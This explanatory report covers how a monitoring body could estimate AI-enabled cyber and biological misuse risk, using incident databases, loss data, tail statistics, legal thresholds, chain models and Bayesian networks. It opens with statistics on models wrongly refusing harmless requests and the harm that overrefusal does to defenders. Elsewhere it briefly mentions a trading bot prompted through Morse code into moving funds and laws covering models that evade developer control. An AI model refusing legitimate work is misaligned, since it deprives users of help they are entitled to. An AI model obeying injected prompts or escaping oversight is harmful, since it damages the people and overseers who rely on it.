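Safeguards on AI models can also hurt defenders. Security staff often need the same techniques as attackers, so a model that refuses too much can hurt them more than criminals, who may turn to another model. One response is to give selected defenders early access. A monitoring body can watch for excessive refusals by recording refusals of legitimate requests alongside refusals of harmful ones. In OpenAI's biological tests, safe responses to the most severe requests rose from 94.3% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 99.8% with GPT-6 Astra, while wrongful refusals of harmless requests rose from 1.1% to 2.2%. The increase in wrongful refusals is small, but such increases could add up over several models.

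A body tracking the balance between attackers and defenders should compare how long each side takes, because comparing how much each has sped up can mislead. Suppose AI cuts the time to write an exploit from 25 days to two, and the time to install the fix from 30 days to five. Attackers have become more than 12 times as fast and defenders only six times as fast, yet the period of exposure falls from five days to three. A hospital that could only cut its installation time to 15 days would be exposed for 13.

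## How large the harm could be

When an attack gets past the defences, the damage depends on how many organisations it reaches and how long each one takes to recover. A simple estimate is:

Harm = organisations hit × loss per organisation per day × days to recover

Suppose ransomware (malicious software that locks files until the victim pays) disables the computers at 20 hospitals, each hospital loses $1m a day, and recovery takes five days. The harm is $100m. If the ransomware reaches 60 hospitals and recovery takes 15 days, the harm is $900m, even though each hospital still loses $1m a day.

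### What makes an attack more damaging

Attackers used to choose between a crude attack on many targets and a careful one on a few, but AI agents can run many careful attacks at once. The criminal who used a coding agent to extort 17 organisations within a month is an early example. The number of organisations each attacker hits per month is a more useful indicator of this change than the total number of victims, which also rises when more people become attackers.

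The faster malware spreads, the more computers it infects before defenders contain it. In May 2017, WannaCry ransomware struck Britain's National Health Service while spreading across 150 countries, as Eling recounts in *The Economic Impact of Extreme Cyber Risks*. If defenders need ten hours to contain the malware, one infection grows to 32 when the number of infected computers doubles every two hours, and to 1,024 when it doubles every hour. A monitoring body can track the doubling time in real outbreaks and exercises, and compare it with the time defenders need to contain the malware.

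Damage that happens quickly may not last. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) describes the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when trading algorithms reacted to one large sell order and to each other's sales. In less than half an hour, US share indices lost almost $1 trillion in value and rebounded. Automated trading had taken years to spread through the market, so the conditions for the crash were visible long before it happened.

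Dependence on a few AI suppliers means that one fault or break-in can affect many organisations. By early 2026, at least 700 million people used leading AI systems every week, according to Bengio and colleagues. The number of users measures exposure, but it is a poor guide to which essential services would stop if a supplier failed. A hospital may buy software from three companies without knowing that all three rely on the same AI model. Pal, Duan and colleagues (2025) map these kinds of dependencies between sectors of the economy. A monitoring body could map dependencies on AI suppliers in the same way and count the essential services that would stop within a day if a given supplier's models became unavailable.

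The harm also grows when AI systems can act inside essential services. The Federation of American Scientists notes that a model that only answers questions has limited ability to act, unlike one with privileged access to safety-critical systems. In May 2026, someone reportedly used a message in Morse code to make an AI-linked trading bot transfer $200,000 in digital tokens. The attacker needed only to prompt the bot, because it was already allowed to move the money. The corresponding indicator is the share of essential services in which AI can make payments, change equipment settings or send out emergency crews without a person's approval.

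Recovery may slow if staff forget how to work without AI. Organisations can measure this in an exercise by switching off their AI systems and timing how long staff take to restore a minimum service by hand. AI may also speed up recovery by helping technicians rebuild damaged systems, so organisations should rely on measured times and not assume that recovery is getting slower.

### What incident records can show

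Two public collections record harm from AI. Volunteers and editors build the AI Incident Database mainly from news stories. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs a monitor that finds incidents automatically. The monitor draws on a service that processes over 150,000 news articles a day, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. By September 2026, it listed about 17,600 incidents and hazards, where a hazard is an event that could have led to harm.

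The AI Incident Database added 109 incidents between February and April 2026 and 148 in the following three months, a rise of 36%. But Atherton (2026), the database's editor, warns in *AI Incident Roundup* against treating such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs. Atherton had searched Kosovo's local news for older cases, and at least 15 of the 148 new entries concern Kosovo. The new entries also include a wrongful arrest from June 2021, so an incident can take five years to appear in the data. Because editors keep adding incidents to past years, a body comparing this year with last year should save a copy of the database at the same point in each year.

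Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, identify three quantities that a raw count mixes together:

Recorded incidents = exposure × harm per unit of exposure × share of harm recorded

Mengesha and colleagues estimate that conversations in which US users sought support from chatbots about suicide or self-harm rose from about 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025. Those in which the chatbot encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, rose from 2.4 million to 4 million, but their share of the total fell from 60% to about a third. The estimate assumes that figures for ChatGPT hold for other chatbots, and Mengesha and colleagues give only a 59% probability to their conclusion that use grew while the rate of harm fell.

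The incident databases gave a very different picture of the same problem. Matching entries in the AI Incident Database described two cases of harm in 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Almost all of the increase came from two entries about large numbers of people or chatbots, one based on a statement by OpenAI about its users. The OECD monitor had 77 matching entries for 2025, but only three individual cases remained after the researchers removed duplicates and general stories. A monitoring body should therefore check what each entry describes before adding up the cases.

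Growing press interest makes incident counts rise even if harm does not. The OECD tries to correct for this by dividing incidents by all AI-related news events. *AI Incidents Analysis and Trends* (2026), a presentation about the OECD's incident monitor, reports that the number of incidents is rising but this ratio is stable. The ratio is also flawed, because a wave of stories about AI companies' share prices would lower it even if harm stayed the same. Incident counts can also understate harm when AI failures become too common to be news. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a study of insurance for AI agents, says this growing under-reporting probably outweighs the effect of press attention.

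The press also favours certain kinds of harm. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which examines 1,331 incidents involving children, notes that sudden and alarming events are more likely to be recorded than slow harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) finds that large, English-speaking AI companies are over-represented. It compares 1,901 incidents with companies' filings to the US financial regulator, but this comparison cannot show whether a company with an incident missing from its filings lost no money or did not disclose the loss.

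The gaps are even worse for deliberate attacks, because failed attempts usually go unrecorded. Mengesha and colleagues tried to classify the trends in AI-enabled cyberattacks and deepfake scams and concluded that the public data were insufficient. Incident databases are still useful for finding new kinds of harm, and their reliable entries set a minimum for the total harm.

### What loss data add

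Loss data measure harm in dollars, which most incident entries do not. People reported $20.9bn in losses from online crime to the FBI in 2025, 26% more than the year before, according to Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026). Fraud accounted for 85% of the total. For the first time, the FBI counted crimes involving AI separately. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* puts losses from these crimes at $893m, from more than 22,000 complaints.

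That is about 4% of all losses, but the FBI says the figure may be too low. Victims of a convincing message may never learn that AI wrote it. As criminals' AI tools improve, victims may recognise their use less often, so the recorded share could fall while the true share rises.

The average loss per AI-related complaint was about $40,000, twice the average for all complaints. About 70% of the AI-related losses came from investment scams, which cost victims far more than most other online crimes whether or not the criminals use AI, so the higher average does not show that AI doubles the damage. Estimating the effect of AI would require comparing investment scams that use it with those that do not.

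Loss figures mostly describe frequent crimes. A year of fraud complaints gives almost no information about an attack that shuts down a power grid, because there may have been no such attack that year.

### What scenarios and analogies can show

Analysts use scenarios and historical comparisons to estimate harms larger than any in the records. The Federation of American Scientists offers two historical comparisons. NotPetya, malware that spread around the world from Ukraine in 2017, caused over $10 billion of damage, and COVID-19 cost the world economy over $10 trillion. The COVID-19 figure is uncertain, since the news report the federation cites for it gives an estimate of $22 trillion.

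The federation uses NotPetya and COVID-19 to suggest what an AI system outside human control might do, because malware and viruses copy themselves and spread through existing weaknesses. It notes that neither is an intelligent adversary, so such a system could do far more harm. NotPetya is the closer comparison for human attackers who use AI, because it was a real attack on computers. Using COVID-19 as a guide to a biological attack assumes that the attackers could obtain a pathogen that spreads as easily, release it successfully and avoid early detection. It also assumes that governments and the public would react similarly, since part of the economic cost came from their efforts to stop the disease.

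Chin uses a different precedent for a biological attack, the 2001 anthrax letters in the United States, which killed five people and infected 17 others. COVID-19 killed millions, so the choice of precedent can change the estimated number of deaths about a millionfold. Any estimate of deaths from AI-assisted bioterrorism therefore depends heavily on the kind of pathogen it assumes.

A scenario is more useful to a monitoring body if it states each assumption separately. For an attack like NotPetya, the assumptions would include the number of companies running the vulnerable software, the speed of spread and the time to recover. The body can then check each assumption against recent incidents and update the estimate of harm when an assumption changes. For example, if the scenario assumes that companies take a month to recover but they have lately needed a week, the estimate is probably too high.

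*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) recommends sorting novel risks into broad bands, each ten times as severe as the last, when there is too little history for a precise figure. NotPetya and COVID-19 are three bands apart. Bands discourage false precision, but they also hide real changes. For example, a rise in expected damage from $12bn to $90bn would stay within one band.

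### Why rare, large events defeat averages

The risk formula uses the average damage from a successful attack. An insurer can estimate the average cost of a stolen car from a few hundred claims, because no single car changes the result much. Cyber losses are different, since one NotPetya can cost more than thousands of ordinary attacks. Statisticians call such losses heavy-tailed and often describe them with a Pareto distribution:

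P(loss > x) = (m / x)^a

Here m is the smallest loss in the data, and a is the tail index, which sets how quickly larger losses become rare. If a is above 1, the mean loss is m × a / (a − 1). If a is 1 or less, the mean is infinite. The table shows what this implies when m is $1 million.

| Tail index | Median loss | Mean loss | Share of attacks that cost over $1bn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | $1.6m | $3m | 1 in 32,000 |
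| 1.2 | $1.8m | $6m | 1 in 4,000 |
| 1.1 | $1.9m | $11m | 1 in 2,000 |
| 1.0 | $2.0m | Infinite | 1 in 1,000 |

A fall in the tail index from 1.2 to 1.1 hardly affects the typical attack, but it nearly doubles the mean. A few dozen incidents are too few to detect the difference. The standard error of an estimated tail index is roughly a / √n, where a is the index and n is the number of incidents. With 36 incidents and a true index of 1.2, the standard error is 0.2, so estimates will usually fall between 0.8 and 1.6. That range is too wide to establish even whether the mean is finite, which requires an index above 1. It would take nearly 600 incidents for the gap between 1.1 and 1.2 to be twice the standard error.

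Averaging the recorded losses directly does not solve the problem. At an index of 1.1, half of the expected loss comes from the one attack in 2,000 that costs more than $1bn. A body's records of 40 attacks have a 98% chance of including none of these, so its average will probably be much too low. After the first such attack, the average will be much too high, even though the underlying risk has not changed.

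Researchers disagree about how heavy the tail of cyber losses is. *Infinite Moments*, a post on the blog Mostly Optimal, summarises a 2025 study by Eling, Ibragimov and Ning that found tail indices consistently below 1, which implies an infinite mean, in every type of cyber data it examined. *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* (2022), however, found a finite mean in complaints to the French Gendarmerie, a national police force. The results may differ partly because the victims who go to the police are not those with the largest losses. Estimates also depend on the choice of model. *Cyber modelling masks scale of potential losses, study finds* reports on research in which different models of the same financial-sector data gave very different estimates.

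Real losses are finite, but if the tail index is below 1, the mean loss depends strongly on the largest possible loss. Suppose the index is 0.8, the smallest loss is $1m and no attack can cost more than $1bn. The mean is then about $16m. If companies come to depend on a single AI supplier and the largest possible loss rises to $10bn, the mean rises to about $28m. The typical attack would still cost the same, so the increase would probably not appear in incident records for years. A body monitoring AI risk therefore needs indicators of exposure and dependence as well as loss data.

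Monitors can report how many attacks a year cost more than $1m, $10m and $100m, instead of a single average. One extreme event adds only one to each count, so the counts are much more stable than an average. The counts at the lower thresholds give the earliest sign of a change, but an increase in small losses does not prove that very large ones have become more likely.

### How laws define a catastrophe

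California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, defines a catastrophic risk as one that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1bn in property damage or loss, in a single incident. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the incident must also involve particular behaviour by the model, such as expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) lists cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control among the other scenarios. The law excludes risks from publicly accessible information.

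The law sets one limit at 50 people killed or seriously injured and the other at $1bn of damage, in effect treating one death or serious injury as equivalent to $20m of damage. An earlier draft set the first limit at 100 people and the second at the same $1bn, which implied $10m.

Researchers sometimes set the threshold far higher. Chin's definition of catastrophic risk gives several million deaths, or severe disruption of the global social and political order, as examples. That death toll is tens of thousands of times the number of casualties in SB 53, so two experts who disagree about whether AI poses a "catastrophic" risk may be using different definitions. The anthrax letters, which Chin ranks among the worst biological attacks in history, harmed 22 people and would not meet either definition.

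SB 53 also sets a lower threshold for events that have already happened. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains that a developer must report a loss of control over a model if it causes even one death or injury. A low threshold is useful for reporting because small failures can give warning of larger ones.

When New York's RAISE Act was still a bill, it required harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, while the California law covers risks that are foreseeable and material. Two laws with the same casualty threshold could therefore cover different events, depending on how closely each ties the harm to the developer.

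### What a fixed cut-off leaves out

A fixed cut-off is easy to understand and hard to argue away after a disaster, but a limit on single incidents ignores harm that accumulates. The AI-related losses reported to the FBI in 2025 came close to $1bn, spread over thousands of crimes. Even ten times that amount would not count as a catastrophe under SB 53 unless a single incident passed the limit. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) therefore includes gradual harms, such as large-scale discrimination, among the risks that society should not tolerate. These are harder to express as a number, but for fraud, whoever sets the limit can add another on the yearly total.

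A total in dollars also doesn't show who bears the loss. Fraud that takes $9,000 from each of 100,000 families costs $900m and stays below the limit, while a $1.1bn loss at one insured company exceeds it, though the families are likely to suffer more. AARP, an organisation for older Americans, notes that Americans aged 60 and over reported $7.7bn in online crime losses in 2025, more than a third of the total. A body can publish losses by age, income and region, and compare them with what people can afford to lose. It also needs to look for harm in places that the international press seldom covers, as Atherton did in Kosovo.

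Loss of trust may not show up in counts of deaths or damaged property. The Federation of American Scientists describes a radiological attack on a city that causes few immediate casualties but widespread panic and long-term economic disruption. False videos and cloned voices can gradually lead people to stop believing genuine warnings. Researchers can survey people about whether they would act on an official alert, but the answers are a weak guide to behaviour in an emergency. A better indicator is how many people follow the instructions in a real alert or an announced drill.

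## Combining the indicators into an estimate of risk

A monitoring body may know that a new model has passed a difficult virology test, that very few people want to start an epidemic, and that an epidemic could kill millions, but still not know how much the model adds to the risk. Analysts can estimate this by multiplying figures for each step between the model and the harm, or by linking the steps in a network of probabilities. They can also ask forecasters how much a particular test result would change the risk.

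### A chain of estimates for a biological attack

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimates the risk that a lone attacker starts an epidemic. The study, from the research organisation GovAI, counts groups of up to five people as lone attackers and defines an epidemic as an outbreak that kills more than 10,000. It multiplies six estimates:

Deaths per year = people × share who could make a virus × share of those who could carry out the rest of the plan × share of those who try each year × chance that a release becomes an epidemic × deaths in an epidemic

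Righetti then changes some of these estimates to reflect a future AI system that passes two tests. In the first, a randomised trial finds that AI raises the share of science graduates who can make an influenza virus in a laboratory by 10 percentage points. In the second, expert judges rate graduates' AI-assisted attack plans as satisfactory. The table shows the estimates before and after the change. The last row is the product of the rows above it.

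| | Biologists with a laboratory doctorate | Science graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with enough money for the equipment | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make the virus | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.05% → 1% |
| Could carry out the rest of the plan | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try, per million able people per year | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Yearly chance of a release | 0.6% → 1.2% | 0.16% → 3.4% | 0.03% → 1.0% |

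Across the three groups, the yearly chance of a release rises from about 0.8% to 5.7%. Righetti assumes that one in five releases would become an epidemic, so the yearly chance of an epidemic rises from about 0.16% to 1.1%. The study's own figures, 0.15% and 1.0%, come from a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws a value for every input from its plausible range and multiplies the values.

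The table also shows a change in who poses most of the risk. Before AI, biologists with doctorates account for about three quarters of it, although they are by far the smallest group. With AI, science graduates account for 60%.

Only part of the increase comes from something a trial would measure. If the graduates' laboratory success rate rises from 1% to 11% and nothing else changes, the chance of an epidemic rises to about 0.47%, which is three times the starting level rather than seven times. The rest of the increase comes from Righetti's assumptions that AI would also help the other two groups with laboratory work, and that more people would try once they knew their chances had improved. Both assumptions are plausible, but a body that receives a trial result should know that two thirds of the estimated increase depends on them.

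AI's help with planning adds nothing to the total, because Righetti keeps the 26% the same. Before AI, the few graduates who could make a virus would be unusually capable or determined, and so better than most at the rest of the plan. With AI, people of more ordinary ability would get that far. Righetti assumes their lower ability roughly cancels out the help they get from AI.

A trial may also overstate what AI does for real attackers. Participants in a three-month trial have reasons to stay to the end, but Righetti estimates that only about a third of would-be attackers who put in one month of effort would put in three. If AI helped only those who stayed, a gain of 10 points in the trial would mean a gain of about 3 points among attackers, but the model uses the full 10. The error could be smaller if AI also made attackers less likely to give up.

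The weakest input is the share of people who would try. Righetti bases it on past plots and on comparisons with other rare violence, such as attempts to assassinate US presidents. Public records can miss a great deal. They suggest about 0.3 incidents a year involving the poison ricin in the United States, but some experts told Righetti that more than ten people a year had such intentions. An error of that size would change the final estimate by a factor of 30. But it would not affect the sevenfold increase, as long as the same error applied before and after AI. A body can therefore rely more on the model's estimate of how much the risk has grown than on its estimate of how large the risk is.

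The 90% ranges are wide, from 0.02% to 1.4% before AI and from 0.15% to 13% with it. Most of the uncertainty comes from inputs that the two estimates share, so the overlap between the ranges doesn't mean that the risk may have stayed the same.

Righetti reports an increase from 2,000 to 14,000 expected deaths a year and values the 12,000 additional deaths at about $100bn. These figures are medians of the simulated results. Multiplying the central estimates, including 2.5 million deaths per epidemic, gives about 4,000 and 28,000 deaths a year. The means of the simulated results are probably higher still, because a few simulations have very large numbers of deaths. A body that compares this risk with others by expected harm should ask for the means.

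The effects of changing two inputs also multiply. In the simulations, expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year if only the graduates' laboratory success rate rises to 10%, and below 33,000 if only their willingness rises to one person per million. If both rise, expected deaths exceed 100,000 a year. If AI also helped attackers to identify viruses that could cause an epidemic, the estimate for the AI scenario would rise from 14,000 deaths to 52,000, mainly because the epidemics would be deadlier.

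Six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts) reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. Their median estimate for the yearly chance of an epidemic rose from 0.1% to 0.6% with AI, and for expected deaths from 2,000 to 8,000. These are close to Righetti's results, given the uncertainty. But the reviewers had read a draft with Righetti's reasoning, which may have moved their estimates closer to the model's. They also disagreed so much that some of their 90% ranges did not overlap. The review is therefore stronger evidence that the model has no obvious mistakes than that its numbers are right.

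### A chain of estimates for cyberattacks

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, use a similar chain for nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states:

Loss per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Some risk models split the probability that a cyberattack succeeds into steps taken from the ATT&CK catalogue, such as getting into a network and moving through it. Each step is assigned a probability of success, given that the attacker has completed the one before. These probabilities multiply, so small improvements at every step can greatly increase the attacker's chance of success. If an attack has five steps that each succeed 60% of the time, the attack succeeds 8% of the time. If AI raises each step to 70%, the attack succeeds 17% of the time.

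The risk model is useful to a monitoring body mainly because it links directly to test results. Murray and colleagues use two benchmarks of 40 tasks each, Cybench, which consists of hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which uses real flaws that companies had paid people to find. They rank the tasks by difficulty. Experts then estimate each input to the chain for an attacker whose AI can do every task up to a certain level of difficulty. After that, a monitoring body can enter a new AI model's test results and get a new estimate of loss without surveying the experts again. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) sets out the same procedure in general form.

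The experts' estimates take a lot of work to collect. Murray and colleagues invited 43 specialists, and nine took part. For a single scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies, each made 50 estimates, discussed them with the others and revised them. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five different experts.

Human experts and simulated experts both made estimates for the ransomware scenario. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, were up to 70% lower. If three quantities that are each 70% too low are multiplied together, the result is too low by a factor of 37. The human experts estimated far larger increases in risk than the simulated experts did, in some cases by more than a factor of ten. The results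 for the other eight scenarios are therefore in doubt, because no human panel made estimates for them, although one specialist checked the results for implausible values.

The AI of late 2025 raised the estimated risk in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all in phishing by amateurs. It lowered the estimate in the other two, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. Murray and colleagues attribute the decreases partly to the simulated experts' view that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, and partly to a flaw in how those experts expressed uncertainty. Their ranges were often narrower than those in the starting estimates, and so left out the worst cases. Suppose an attack has a 90% chance of costing $1m and a 10% chance of costing $100m, for an average of $10.9m. An estimator who replaces this with a flat $2m has doubled the typical loss but cut the average by more than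 80%.

The model has gaps that better estimates would not fix. It assumes that the AI has no safeguards, so attackers can use all its capabilities, and that defenders do not respond. It also can't estimate the risk from a type of attack that nobody attempts today, because it multiplies a starting number of attackers, which in that case is zero. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact figures, which they published so that experts could pinpoint where they disagree.

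The estimates for "current" AI apply to models that solved 55% of the Cybench tasks and 12.5% of the BountyBench tasks. Murray and colleagues also made higher estimates for an AI that can solve all of these tasks. Given the progress in 2026, the higher estimates are probably the better guide to what attackers can now do.

### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network is a diagram of probabilities that analysts can update when they learn something new. Jackson and colleagues recommend using one to judge when AI-enabled cyber threats have become intolerable, and use phishing as their case study. Each node stands for something uncertain, such as the quality of a phishing message, and has a set of possible states. An arrow from one node to another means that the second has conditional probabilities, which depend on the state of the first.

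Here is an invented network with three nodes, for a single phishing message:

| Node | Depends on | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| The sender used a capable AI model | Nothing | 30% |
| The message is of expert quality | Whether the sender used AI | 80% with AI, 20% without |
| The recipient gives away a password | The quality of the message | 10% if expert, 2% if not |

The share of expert-quality messages is 0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 20% = 38%. The chance that a message obtains a password is then 0.38 × 10% + 0.62 × 2%, or about 5.0%.

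Suppose investigators find that criminals' use of AI has doubled, to 60% of messages. The analyst changes the first node, and the network recalculates the others. The share of expert messages rises to 56% and the chance of obtaining a password to 6.5%. In a sector that receives a million such messages a year, this increase means about 14,000 more stolen passwords.

Evidence can also work backwards, from an effect to its cause. With the original 30%, an analyst learns that a message has obtained a password and wants to know whether its sender used AI. A message written with AI succeeds 8.4% of the time (0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 2%). Bayes' rule gives:

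P(AI | password) = P(AI) × P(password | AI) / P(password) = 0.3 × 8.4% / 5.04% = 50%

A single theft has raised the probability that the sender used AI from 30% to 50%. A chain of estimates that produces only a total for harm does not allow this kind of update. The network in Murray and colleagues' study does not fully allow it either. They simplified the network to calculate the overall chance of success, so it can't show how success at one step changes the probability of another.

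If the analyst had read the message and found it to be of expert quality, the probability of AI use would have risen to 63%. Learning afterwards that the message had worked would not change that figure, because in this network AI affects success only through the quality of the text. That assumption may well be false, because AI can also help criminals choose the people most likely to respond. Including that effect would require another arrow in the network. Better data on the existing nodes won't correct errors caused by a missing arrow, so Jackson and colleagues want analysts to review the structure regularly as well as the numbers.

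Networks can combine expert opinion with data. Jackson and colleagues describe a method that treats an expert's estimate as if it came from a number of observations, which depends on how confident the expert is. Suppose an expert thinks that 20% of phishing messages are of expert quality, and the analyst gives this estimate the weight of ten messages. Investigators then find that 14 of 40 real messages are of expert quality. The combined estimate is (2 + 14) / (10 + 40) = 32%. As more data arrive, the expert's opinion has less effect on the estimate.

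Engineers use such networks for accidents that are too rare for ordinary statistics, including ship collisions and cascading failures in chemical plants. But the number of probabilities required for a node grows quickly with the number of arrows leading into it. A node that depends on five others, each with two states, requires 32 sets of probabilities. If each of the five has five states, it requires 3,125. This is one reason Murray and colleagues tied each input to a single benchmark, even where several were relevant.

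The data may also be biased. Jackson and colleagues warn that security companies' reports can exaggerate a threat to increase demand for their products, so analysts should combine several kinds of source. Checking the finished network is harder. One test they propose is whether it would have predicted known cases, such as the GTG-1002 espionage campaign, from the evidence available beforehand, but there are so few such cases that a poor network could pass by luck.

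A monitoring body can use both networks and Monte Carlo simulation. Jackson and colleagues prefer networks to Monte Carlo simulation, which they say typically needs historical data. But Murray and colleagues ran a Monte Carlo simulation on a Bayesian network and took its ranges from expert estimates.

### Forecasts that depend on an indicator

A body can ask forecasters directly how the risk would change if an indicator reached a certain value, instead of estimating every step. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters how likely people were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then repeated the question, supposing that AI had reached a particular capability by early 2026. The experts' median answers come from the Forecasting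 Research Institute's summary of the study.

| Assumption | Median expert's estimate of the yearly risk |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of several teams of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make an influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with strong safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

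These figures are easy to use because each connects something measurable to a level of risk. The last two rows also estimate what a set of measures would achieve. They are not directly comparable with the bioterrorism model, which covers only deliberate attacks by very small groups and counts any epidemic with more than 10,000 deaths.

The forecasts of when AI would reach the capability were much less accurate. Most participants expected AI to match the best team of virologists only after 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, OpenAI's o3 model had matched it by April 2025, within months of the survey. AI had probably also met another of the conditions, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats.

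A forecaster who puts the overall risk at 0.3%, and the risk if AI passes the test at 1.5%, can't consistently give AI more than a 20% chance of passing, since 20% of 1.5% is already 0.3%. Once o3 had matched the virologists, the 0.3% no longer applied, and the experts' own figures pointed to a risk of 1.5%.

A body could also conclude that the test was a weaker sign of danger than the experts had believed. A later study, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, partly supports this. Before the result of the laboratory trial with 153 novices was known, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters to predict it. The median forecaster expected 27% of the novices with AI to complete the core tasks, and 12% of those with only the internet. The actual figures were 5.2% and 6.6%. Virologists were the least accurate, with a median forecast of 40% for the AI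 group, while superforecasters predicted 16%.

Forecasters had expected AI to pass the written test years later than it did, and they had expected too much from AI in the laboratory. A body using conditional forecasts for biological risk would do better to tie them to laboratory trials than to written tests, even though trials take longer.

Parry and colleagues collected forecasts of that kind. If 25% of novices in a repeat of the trial succeeded with AI and 5% without it, the median estimate of the yearly risk of a major human-caused outbreak would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%. If half succeeded, it would rise to 1.3%. A fivefold increase in the success rate would therefore roughly double the estimated risk. This is consistent with the bioterrorism model, where other obstacles remain after AI has removed one.

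Three months after the first survey, 65 of the forecasters answered again, now knowing the trial result. Their median estimate of the risk fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The answers were much closer together than before. But the forecasters had seen one another's estimates as well as the trial result, so some of them may have moved towards the group, which would make their agreement weak evidence of accuracy.

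Ten years without such an epidemic would do little to show whether the true risk is 0.3% or 1.5% a year. The chance of seeing no such epidemic in that time is 97% at the lower risk and 86% at the higher.

A conditional forecast can also mix the effect of a capability with the effects of other changes. Forecasters told to assume that AI passes a virology test in early 2026 may infer that AI is improving quickly in general, and raise their risk estimates further. The gap between 0.3% and 1.5% is then larger than the effect of virology skills alone, so a safeguard that removed only those skills would reduce the risk by less than that gap.

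The forecasts also do not independently confirm the chain of estimates. Righetti, who also worked on the survey, used answers from the same 46 experts and 22 forecasters to help set inputs for the bioterrorism model. If those experts share a mistaken belief about how hard laboratory work is, it will affect both the forecasts and the model's results.

### Cox's objection to multiplying averages

Louis Anthony Cox argued in 2008 that multiplying threat, vulnerability and consequence can rank risks in the wrong order, because the three terms often rise and fall together. For example, two sites might have equal consequences. At site A, threat and vulnerability are both always 0.5, so their product is 0.25. At site B, both are 0.9 half of the time and 0 the other half, so their product is 0.81 half of the time and 0 the other half, which averages 0.405. Site B is therefore more dangerous. But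 multiplying site B's average threat by its average vulnerability (0.45 × 0.45) gives about 0.20, which wrongly ranks it as safer than site A.

The general rule is:

Average of (threat × vulnerability) = average threat × average vulnerability + covariance

The covariance measures how much threat and vulnerability move together. It is zero at site A and about 0.20 at site B, so leaving it out omits half of site B's risk. AI could easily create the pattern seen at site B. When a new model finds a flaw in widely used software, more attackers try to break in and each attempt is more likely to succeed. Both fall again once users have repaired the flaw.

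Gerald Brown and Cox added in 2011 that terrorists study their options before they act, so their choices depend on what they find out, while an analyst's probabilities reflect only what the analyst knows. If one of two doors is unlocked and the analyst can't tell which, the analyst would put the chance of getting in through each door at 50%, but a burglar who tries both handles will always get in.

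Attackers also respond to defences, so a risk estimate that treats their choice of target as fixed can lead to the wrong decision. Suppose a gang attacks one hospital a year, each successful attack costs $10m, and the gang picks the weaker target. Its chance of success is 40% at the first hospital and 30% at the second. The health ministry can either cut the chance of success at the first hospital to 10%, or spend the same money on both hospitals and cut the chances to 25% and 15%. If the ministry assumes that the gang will always attack the first hospital, the expected loss is $1m under the first plan and $2.5m under the second. But under the first plan the gang would switch to the second hospital, and the expected loss would be $3m, so the second plan is better.

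### What defenders of the formula can reply

The formula is correct despite the correlation if analysts follow RAND's definition and use the vulnerability at the time of an attack. At site B, attacks happen only when vulnerability is 0.9, so the calculation is 0.45 × 0.9, which gives the correct 0.405. The mistake was to use the average vulnerability over all periods, including those when nobody attacks.

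This reply is sound in theory but hard to apply, because an inspector who visits site B on random days will find the average of 0.45. Analysts have to estimate how strong the defences are when attackers choose to strike. Righetti does something similar by estimating the later stages of a plot only for people who have already made a virus. Murray and colleagues estimate each step given success at the one before, and make every step depend on what the AI can do. This removes some of the hidden correlation, but not correlation from causes outside the model.

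The reply to the problem of adaptation is weaker. Analysts can model an attacker who chooses a target after seeing the defences, as in the hospital example. But they then need to know what attackers want, what they can find out and how easily they can switch targets, all of which is at least as uncertain as the threat estimate it replaces. Righetti notes that researchers debating such estimates have suggested ways to improve them, including simple models and a wide range of expert views.

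How much the objection matters depends on the decision. A body that wants to know whether a new AI model has raised the risk can compare two estimates that assume the same defences, so attackers' responses to new defences do not affect the comparison. Those responses matter a great deal when the body is choosing what to protect. It can then calculate the loss twice, first assuming that attackers keep their present targets and then assuming that they move to the weakest one. If the same measure is best in both cases, the body can go ahead without knowing how attackers will respond. If not, finding out how easily attackers can switch targets is worth more than refining any other number in the model.

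## Deciding when a change is large enough to act on

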